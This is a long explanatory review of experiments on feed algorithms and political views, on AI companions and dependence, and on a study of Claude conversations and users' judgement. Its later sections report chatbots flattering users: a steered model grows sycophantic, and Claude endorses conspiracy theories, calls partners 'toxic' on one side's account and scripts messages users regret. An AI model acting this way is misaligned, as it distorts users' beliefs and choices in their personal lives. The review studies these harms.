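The Facebook experiments took the algorithm away from people who were used to it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested giving it to people who weren't. In 2023, X's users could choose between "Following", a chronological feed, and "For you", an algorithmic one. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement, and paid them to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

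About a quarter of them, 1,206 people, had been using the chronological feed. Comparing those who stayed on it with those who moved to the algorithmic feed gives the effect of switching the algorithm on. The other 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, and comparing those who stayed with those who moved gives the effect of switching it off. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, with positive numbers for more engagement or more conservative views.

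| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Party loyalty and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

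All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off were. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Among people who switched the algorithm on, 25.2% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the combined measure runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be a third of the estimate or nearly twice it. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

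Sample size is unlikely to explain the asymmetry, because far more people tested switching the algorithm off than switching it on. The published figures imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for the effect of switching off on the combined measure, so it moved people back towards liberal views very little, if at all.

### Why switching off didn't undo it

The researchers collected the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would get on each feed. The algorithmic feed had a slightly larger share of conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% against 14.6%) and almost the same share of liberal posts (33.0% against 32.0%). The feeds differed much more in who was posting. News outlets supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

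People then began to follow some of the accounts they came across. Those who switched the algorithm on became 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. Gauthier and colleagues also found that, by the end, a chronological feed for these people would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

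Suppose Sam switches the algorithm on, sees an activist's posts about burglaries and follows the account. If he goes back to the chronological feed, he will still see the activist's posts, because that feed shows everyone he follows. People who had used the algorithm for years would already have been following such accounts, so they still saw much of the same political content after switching it off.

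This explanation is convincing but incomplete. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the last step is an inference. Only 2,387 participants let the researchers see whom they followed, and 556 of those had started on the chronological feed. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from those who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues found that age, education and other recorded differences didn't explain the asymmetry, but they can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control. The participants were already using X, so the experiment can't show how the algorithm affects new users.

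Other weaknesses are less serious. About 22% of participants dropped out, in almost equal numbers from each feed, though people who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to leave. The conclusions held when the researchers recalculated the results under extreme assumptions about who had left. Around 85% of participants said they stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and a browser extension confirmed this for 89% of those who installed it. The main analysis compares people by the feed they were assigned, even if they used the other one, so participants who didn't comply would tend to make the effects look smaller.

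The date of the experiment matters more, because X has rebuilt its ranking system since the summer of 2023, and its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump a year after the experiment. The shift to the right may have depended on the time and place. In comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued that the algorithm promoted whatever was most engaging, which in that setting was conservative content. The same kind of ranking might push people to the left elsewhere.

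### Hostile posts may matter more than one-sided ones

Showing people more opposing views has reduced polarisation in some experiments and increased it in others, so a lack of those views may not be what divides people. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested another explanation, that people come to dislike the other side because their feeds contain so much hostility towards it. Ranking by engagement tends to favour hostile posts because people reply to them.

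The study included 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and whose feeds contained some politics. A browser extension sent each person's "For you" feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working together. Posts that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of what people saw. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts far down some people's feeds and adding extra ones to others'.

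People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The two groups moved by similar amounts in opposite directions, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but both intervals come close to zero. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but their answers no longer showed this by the end of the study. The final survey came a day after the experiment, so the change in warmth might also have faded soon afterwards.

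A much longer experiment suggests that such changes can last while the new ranking continues. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a similar extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans for up to six months, starting before the 2024 election. Participants got either the ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives. Some promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, one also ranked insults and outrage lower, and another added news from outlets across the political spectrum.

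Taken together, the alternatives reduced the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees, and a broader index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. People felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. But they weren't more empathetic towards the other side, better informed about the news or less supportive of political violence. Nearly 17,000 people answered the first survey but only about 3,700 answered the last, though the researchers found no significant differences between those who left and those who stayed. The extension worked only on computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds.

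Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with the average rise in American affective polarisation, about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades. By that measure, the alternative rankings reversed about two and a half years of the rise. Feeds can explain at most part of that rise, because it began long before they existed.

### YouTube and the rabbit hole

Critics accuse YouTube of leading viewers step by step towards extreme videos. This is hard to check from viewing records, since a person who watches ten partisan videos in a row may have gone looking for them.

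In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts to separate what the system recommends from what a person looks for. Each of the more than 150 accounts watched the videos that a real person had watched, for half as long as that person had. An account with the same history could then follow the recommendations mechanically. Gauthier and colleagues count the study among several that found little evidence of filter bubbles on YouTube and Google.

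*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on people whose main finding is stated in the title. Stray and colleagues group it with experiments on simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to everyday use. A brief session is also a poor test of a process that is supposed to take months. Still, the two studies are evidence against the popular idea that an algorithm quickly turns ordinary viewers into extremists.

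### Why the results differ

The main experiments on real feeds can look contradictory:

| Experiment | Change | Length | Views on issues | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content, Facebook | 3 months | No significant effect | No significant effect |
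| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on, X | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations to the right | No significant effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off, X | 7 weeks | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts, X | 1 week | – | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, three platforms | Up to 6 months | – | Gap smaller by 1.5 degrees |

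The length of the experiments explains little of the difference in their results, since the shortest found an effect and two of the longest didn't. The direction of the switch explains more. In all three experiments that removed the algorithm or like-minded posts, people kept the accounts they followed and whatever opinions they had already formed. Experiments that pay people to leave a platform also cut them off from those accounts, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that these experiments have had some political effects. For instance, leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced a measure of polarisation, but that measure included what kind of news people had seen, and the change in their feelings about the parties wasn't significant on its own.

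The platforms also differ in how much political content people see. Nearly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared with about 7% of the median Facebook feed. The studies classify posts differently and the X study's participants were active users, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain all of it. Changing how Facebook ranks political posts therefore affects a smaller share of what its users see.

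People's feelings about the parties are long-held and stable, while many are still making up their minds about a new criminal case or a foreign war. This could be why X's algorithm changed opinions about the news but not affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues did change people's feelings on the same platform, most likely because they changed the amount of hostile content far more. Their extension removed about 91% of hostile posts, whereas switching from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one replaces one feed full of political quarrels with another.

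Some of the disagreement is also about wording. Stray and colleagues' statistically significant effect on polarisation was 0.027 standard deviations, and most of Nyhan and colleagues' "null" estimates were within 0.03 of zero. The headlines "Feeds divide people" and "Feeds don't divide people" could both describe effects of about this size.

None of these experiments changed what other people post. Milli and colleagues note that ranking might reward politicians and journalists for being nasty. If it does, all feeds get nastier, including the chronological ones used for comparison. To test whether the X result holds elsewhere, researchers would need to switch an algorithm on for people who have never used it, preferably on several platforms and for longer than seven weeks.

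### Does a lasting change of view mean a loss of autonomy?

Suppose that seven weeks after Sam followed the activist, he thinks crime matters more than healthcare. The feed caused this change and it may well last, but a good book could have done the same. On John Christman's historical test, whether Sam holds the view autonomously depends on whether he would accept how he came to hold it. He might accept it because the activist had pointed out a real problem. Or he might be annoyed to learn that the software chose those posts because they were likely to hold his attention, and that it had also cut posts from the news outlets he could have checked them against.

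*Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, Costa's summary from one of the universities involved in the experiment, suggests that people changed their views "without necessarily realizing why". That is plausible, but Gauthier and colleagues didn't ask participants about it or measure it.

Sam also chose to follow the activist, so the posts he saw later were partly his own doing, even if the algorithm first showed him the account. Republicans and independents moved most, which complicates the question further. The philosopher Belén Laspra told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm seems to have influenced particular opinions within people's existing outlook without changing their political identity. Someone who already leaned to the right might regard the new opinions as a better expression of their values. A critic might reply that such a person was easier for the feed to sway,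 and the survey answers would be the same in either case.

Persistence doesn't settle it either. Sam's view may last because he has good reasons for it, or because the activist repeats it to him every morning. A better test would be to show participants how the feed had chosen their posts, give them the best opposing evidence and see whether they still held the view. If nothing could change their minds, they would fail Fischer and Ravizza's test of whether reasons can still change what a person does. Researchers could use the same method with people a chatbot has persuaded.

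Feelings raise a slightly different problem, because people may not notice what is changing how they feel. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74.2% of participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience of X, though they had agreed to install it. If a platform secretly re-ranked everyone's feed to make people like their political opponents more, Susser and colleagues' objection to hidden influence might still apply. The platform could partly answer that objection by explaining the ranking and letting people switch it off, but if the X experiment's findings hold, switching it off may not undo much of the effect.

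## Do AI companions leave users dependent or lonelier?

The woman who told her companion about the quarrel with her sister went to bed calmer. If she does the same every night for a year, she might come to need those conversations, or she might grow lonelier because she has stopped ringing her friends. One could happen without the other, since she could badly miss the companion while still having plenty of friends, or drift away from people without caring much which app fills her evening. Randomised trials lasting up to four weeks have found some growing attachment but little lasting change in loneliness in either direction.

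### Liking it less and wanting it more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from a thing, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but they can diverge. A smoker may hardly enjoy the twentieth cigarette of the day and still go out in the rain to buy another packet. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether relationship-seeking chatbots, which invite a personal bond, also cause wanting and liking to diverge.

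For this they had to control how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship, much as a drug trial controls the dose. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained an extra list of numbers, a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of replies in which one reply invited a bond and the other avoided it. They then added this vector partway through the model's processing:

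steered activations = ordinary activations + (λ × steering vector)

The dose, λ, had five possible values from −1 to 1. At 0 the model, Meta's Llama 3.1, replied as usual. Positive doses made it joke, claim feelings and show a personal interest in the user, while negative doses made it cold and formal. Written instructions can have similar effects, but a user can often undo them by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. The steered model barely changed when simulated users tried this.

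Of the 2,028 British adults who signed up for the main trial, 1,996 took part, chatting for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned the dose, the topic (personal matters or government policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About nine in ten participants stayed to the end. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation, and most answered questions again a month later.

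The table compares people who had the positive doses with people who had the negative ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Average effect of relationship-seeking | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change |
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 | The gap shrank |
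| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | The gap grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end only |

People came to find the warm chatbots much less appealing, but became sadder about parting from them. The effects were largest at a dose of 0.5, and the strongest dose put people off. The researchers scored the median model released in 2025 as equivalent to a dose of about 0.28, and this figure was rising. Memory made little difference to attachment, which is surprising given how much users of companion apps seem to value a shared past.

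The evidence about wanting is weaker than the evidence about liking. Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and the difference between doses in how fast it rose was only just statistically significant. At the end, 44% of participants chose to take extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot. Participants were twice as likely to do this as people who had chatted only once, but on average they were no more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking chatbots than to cold ones. The vector also made the model more sycophantic, so some of the attachment may have been a response to flattery.

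The last row of the table is unusual evidence of a preference shift because people were randomly assigned to chatbots, so the chatbot must have caused the difference in how much they wanted AI companionship afterwards. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that desire a month later. The finding doesn't settle whether anyone lost autonomy. Someone who discovers that they enjoy confiding in a chatbot may have learned something useful about themselves, though that interpretation fits less well if they are enjoying it less over time.

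Kirk and colleagues also found that wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of participants, which they describe as a signal of dependency forming. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated. The 23% figure therefore doesn't show that 23% of people became dependent. The comparison between randomly assigned chatbots is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters, one more did for every 11 people.

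### A better evening, but not a better month

After each conversation, people who had talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot felt 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale than people who had talked to a cold one. This advantage shrank over the weeks and didn't lead to better health. At the end of the month, the two groups' emotional health was the same, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so even a benefit the size of leaving Facebook (0.06) is unlikely. For social health, which covered loneliness and contact with other people, the difference was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10.

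People who spent the month discussing personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. This could mean that talking to a chatbot about one's problems does harm. But compared with people who had chatted only once, the personal group was no worse off and the policy group was better off. The personal conversations may simply have taken up time that something more stimulating could have filled. (Chance didn't decide who went into the single-conversation study, so this second comparison is less reliable.)

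Other experiments, including those by De Freitas and colleagues on loneliness, fit the same pattern of brief relief. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes the benefit as relief of "state loneliness", or how lonely someone feels at the moment. A chat can help with that, as a good film can, without changing how many people the user could call in a crisis.

The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues also found little effect. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports that neither the kind of chatbot nor the kind of conversation significantly affected loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Heavier users did worse, and people who trusted the chatbot more or felt more drawn to it scored higher for dependence and problematic use. But the trial did not randomly assign how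 long people used the chatbot or how they felt about it, so it can't show that either caused the worse outcomes.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups showed no significant difference in loneliness or social health. After one and two weeks, the Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support than the game players, but the difference was gone by the third week. It is unclear whether this desire is good for users, since it might lead them to call a friend or to open the app again.

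Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were much more likely to think it had helped their relationships with friends and family, but their scores on a separate scale of social health did not show this benefit. The scale may have missed a real improvement, or people who enjoyed the chatbot may have credited it with improvements it hadn't caused.

In another trial, reported in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 296 students in their first semester at university, when many people are short of friends. Every day for two weeks, the students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a chatbot designed to be supportive, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less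 lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop at around 9%.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to treat loneliness with software, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot made students lonelier. Students lose something valuable by using a companion if they would otherwise have messaged a classmate, but not if they would have sat alone doing nothing. The fellow student also had an advantage over any chatbot, because the two students might meet in person.

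These last two trials were small. With about 78 people in each group, Guingrich and Graziano had a good chance of detecting only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more, though measuring people several times can lower that threshold. For the student trial, the threshold is about 0.4 if its three groups were equal in size. Both trials could therefore have missed a modest benefit or harm from a companion. The British trial was large enough to detect small effects, but it mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it provides less evidence about how using a chatbot compares with not using one.

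### A year with a companion

Observational studies have followed people for much longer. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Folk and Dunn, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to see which came first, loneliness or social use of chatbots. The answer depended on the measure. When Folk and Dunn used a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

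Both results could be right. A person can feel more isolated in the evenings without having lost a friend, and the broader measure changes slowly, so it may not move much in a year. A single question is usually less precise than a longer scale, but random imprecision tends to hide associations instead of creating them. A bigger concern is that the analyses were exploratory, and Folk and Dunn themselves urge caution. Researchers who try several measures are more likely to find a pattern in one of them by chance.

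*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The heaviest users at the start mostly remained heavy users, and they later used chatbots more for companionship and confided in them more. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Another 108 people had stopped using Character.AI. How much users had confided in it at the start didn't predict whether they would stop.

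People who kept up heavy use had lower well-being at the end of the study, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being at the start. They also spent less time with other people in person, which explained most of the association. The researchers consider this consistent with displacement, the idea that time with a companion replaces time with people.

The result is also consistent with other explanations. The figures for time with people, final well-being and later chatbot use all come from the same survey. Someone whose closest friend had moved abroad that year would see fewer people, feel worse and perhaps chat more with a character, even if the character did no harm. The effect was also small. A person whose use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, which corresponds to a difference in well-being of about 0.02. Nearly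 two-thirds of the original participants didn't answer the second survey. The researchers adjusted for who returned, but people who were doing very badly, or who had happily moved on, may be missing.

A Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users, described by DIGIT, found that users with fewer social ties were more likely to use chatbots for company. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that using chatbots mainly for company was in turn associated with lower well-being. This is also a correlation, and much of it could predate people's use of the app.

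### When a company changes the companion

Companies have deleted AI companions and altered their personalities overnight, which no company can do to a human friend. A study by Do and colleagues found 30 such changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, users completely lost a service, character or model. Replika removed erotic role-play without warning in February 2023. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and some users protested that they had lost a friend.

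Do and colleagues cite a study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Many described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. After the change to Replika, some users could still talk to their companion but felt it had become someone else, and they mourned the old one.

To look for a wider pattern, Do and colleagues analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments from communities devoted to the apps, covering 19 of the changes. They used software to identify language expressing distress, and compared the two weeks after each change with the 90 days before it. They also tracked communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for anything affecting Reddit in general.

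On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal language by 11.5%, though the uncertainty interval for suicidal language included no increase. If the software had flagged 20 of every 1,000 posts for suicidal language beforehand, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 22. Suicidal language and loneliness increased much more when a change took away something the relationship depended on. Loneliness also rose more when the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to save their conversations. Stress began to subside within the two weeks.

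These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical update. The researchers included a change only if users had lost access altogether or there was a record of users objecting to it. People who post about an app on Reddit are also probably more attached to it than most users. And a community can sound more distressed because different people are posting, even if no individual feels worse.

Grief shows that a bond mattered to someone, but not that it was bad for them. People grieve for dogs too, and that isn't usually taken as a sign of dependence. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes a stricter standard, that a bond is a concern if the person repeatedly struggles to adapt when it changes and this disrupts their life. Two weeks of Reddit posts can't show whether that happened.

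The losses do show that users are vulnerable because they have almost no say in whether the relationship continues, which is easy to overlook while a companion is working well. Half of the 30 changes were made at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons, so a measure that protects some users can hurt others. Warning people seems to help. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when they knew in advance that a conversation with an AI would end, especially if they were strongly attached.

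### Is "addiction" the right word?

Many users think they have become dependent. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes a study of Reddit posts by teenagers struggling to give up companions. Across 318 posts, the researchers found all six components of behavioural addiction, meaning addiction to an activity such as gambling rather than to a drug, according to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*. The components are the activity's growing importance in a person's life, using it to improve one's mood, needing more and more of it, distress on stopping, inner conflict and relapse. Another team examined 334 posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared they were. Some couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot or felt anxious when they tried to quit, Neuroscience News reports.

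Such posts are good evidence that some people are suffering, but they can't establish a disorder. The researchers chose posts by people who were already worried, and finding six components across 318 posts doesn't mean that any one person had all six. Many of the components also fit things that people simply love. Someone newly in love, for example, thinks about the other person constantly, feels better in their company and is miserable when they leave.

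*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis. Some researchers have borrowed criteria from psychiatry's manual of disorders, and others have adapted questionnaires about gaming or social media. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) argue that the addiction framework is useful, partly because clinicians have begun to report intensive chatbot use that may have worsened delusions in vulnerable people. Their proposal is based on early observations, and delusions are a different problem from being unable to stop using a chatbot.

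The best experimental evidence for the sceptics comes from Guingrich and Graziano, who contacted their participants again four weeks after the trial, when they were no longer being paid. The word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, Replika, according to De Freitas's review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This suggests that companions don't quickly become a habit for ordinary people. But those participants hadn't chosen to have a companion, and, as with gambling, some people could become dependent even if most who try it don't. Kirk and colleagues paid people in the British trial to keep chatting, so that trial can't show who would have returned without pay.

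The term "attachment" is disputed too. Harvard D3 lists four signs psychologists look for in attachment between people, which De Freitas applies to companions: wanting to stay close to the other, feeling distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to face the world. The trials and the Reddit posts contain some evidence of the first three. The fourth matters most for autonomy, but there is little sign of it in the experiments, where a month of warm conversation left people's social and emotional health roughly unchanged. If companions provide comfort without that security, the bond is at best an incomplete version of what people get from a parent or partner.

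A more direct test of addiction would be to pay people who already use a companion every day to stop for a month, as economists did with Facebook. Researchers could see how many managed it, how they felt in the first week and the fourth, and whether they spent the time with other people. The results might well differ between people who chat for fun and people who have nobody else.

### How many people are dependent?

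Estimates of dependence on chatbots vary so much that they are hard to use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% had questionnaire scores indicating light to moderate dependence, a category too broad to identify the people in trouble. Participants in the ChatGPT trial, however, scored close to the minimum for emotional dependence. Another survey, summarised in Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*, found no significant overall association between dependence on chatbots and mental well-being, so a high score may often be harmless.

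In a survey before the British trial, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% said they did so every day. If the same is true of the UK's roughly 55 million adults, about 2.2 million people do this daily. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 1.7 to 2.7 million. The true figure could lie outside that range because the participants came from a website for paid online studies and may use more technology than other adults. The survey also dates from spring 2025, and AI use has grown since.

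Most of those 2.2 million people are probably not dependent in a way that should worry them. Daily use is uncommon even among regular users of AI companions. In the survey of 404 such users in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, 15% logged on every day and 42% a few times a week. More than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. But if one daily user in a hundred had a serious problem, a rate assumed only for illustration, that would be 22,000 people in the UK. A trial of 2,000 ordinary adults would probably include at most one of them.

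### Who gains, and who is at risk?

Isolated people seem to benefit most from AI companions in the short term, since a companion is available when nobody else is, but they may also be at the greatest risk of harm. *Self-Expansion Through AI* sums up earlier research as showing that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness, particularly among users who already lack support from other people. The evidence is mostly correlational, but the mechanism is plausible, since time spent with a chatbot is less likely to leave someone without human contact if they have several close friends.

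How lonely people are may matter less than how they see the chatbot. In the Replika trial, loneliness at the start didn't predict how humanlike people found it, but wanting company and support did. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported the greatest benefit to their relationships. In the ChatGPT trial, those who felt most drawn to the chatbot were the most dependent on it. The people who believe they gain the most from a companion may therefore often be the ones who would find it hardest to give up. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users for *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* and stress that intimacy with a companion also depends on age and on how a person tends to form attachments.

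Much less is known about children. The British and Replika trials recruited only adults, Folk and Dunn followed adults, and the students who texted strangers were at university. But Zhang and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Teenagers are still learning how to make up after a quarrel or put up with a dull friend. A companion might let a shy teenager rehearse these skills or avoid the practice they need, and a month-long trial with adults can't show which happens.

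Some younger children have already lost a companion called Moxie, a small robot for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. Its maker wound down the service after a funding round collapsed. Do and colleagues cite research that documented emotional distress after the loss. Their own analysis found no reliable sign that changes affecting vulnerable groups led to more distress on Reddit, but few of the changes affected such groups, and young children generally don't post there.

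Researchers have good reason to hesitate before assigning children to a relationship-seeking chatbot for a year, but they might learn from changes companies have already made. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, after legal and regulatory pressure that followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Some users who lost access were very distressed. Users who had just turned 18 kept their companions, so researchers could compare them with users a few months younger, given the company's records and the users' consent. The main difficulty would be finding out how many of the 17-year-olds had told the app their real age.

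## Do people hand their judgement over to chatbots?

Besides seeking comfort, the woman who quarrelled with her sister may ask a chatbot whether her sister was being manipulative, whether she herself was right to hang up, and what she should write in the morning. If she accepts the answers without questioning them, she has let them replace her own judgement about what happened, who was to blame and what to do.

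The largest study of how often people hand their judgement over to chatbots is *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors released in January 2026. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations with a severe risk of users handing over their judgement were rare, but the risk was much more common when people discussed their personal lives. Users tended to like the conversations that carried this risk.

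### Three ways to be disempowered

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the land is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. Or the person might know the facts but come to believe, under pressure they don't notice, that economic needs outweigh protecting nature. In the third case, the person wants to save the forest but is short of time, and lets the chatbot draft a public comment that misstates their position.

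The definition concerns one situation, so someone who sends the wrong comment may still be able to write a better one next week. Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment, so a driver who relies on GPS is no less empowered for being unable to navigate by the stars. The definition is broader than a loss of autonomy in one respect, because an honest factual error counts even if nobody manipulated or deceived the person.

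Transcripts rarely show what users value, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They reason that doctors have a lot of this potential because patients depend on them for both treatment and an understanding of their own health. Whether a patient is actually disempowered depends on what the doctor does.

### What the Claude conversations contained

The conversations came from one week in December 2025. One Claude model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

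| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Inauthentic value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions at odds with the user's values | The user outsources decisions across many parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

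Each severe rate is below 1 in 1,000. Some conversations may appear in more than one row, but if none did, about 1 in 700 would have severe potential of some kind.

The rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. The overall rates were low, but if people had 100 million chatbot conversations a day and Claude's were typical, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for false beliefs.

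In the conversations that risked false beliefs, Claude agreed too readily with what users already suspected, typically about what someone else was thinking. This was more common than inventing facts, which Claude seldom did. In the conversations about values, it labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story. In the conversations about actions, it usually supplied complete scripts. Some users got romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, and were told how many hours to wait before sending them.

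Users asked for all this and seldom objected to what they got. Anthropic concludes that people were giving up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude wasn't overriding them. This seems a fair description of the transcripts, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which trains Claude to answer such requests.

### From potential to actual harm

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Some users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. In another 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600, users took actions that seemed at odds with their values. Many had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no signs that the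 potential had become real for value judgements.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low. The method detects harm only if the user reveals it in the same conversation, and someone who has ruined a friendship by sending a message the chatbot wrote may not come back to report it. Most of those who adopted false beliefs still held them, so they saw nothing to regret. But regret is also an imperfect sign that an action was inauthentic, because people regret messages they wrote themselves, especially when the reply is unkind.

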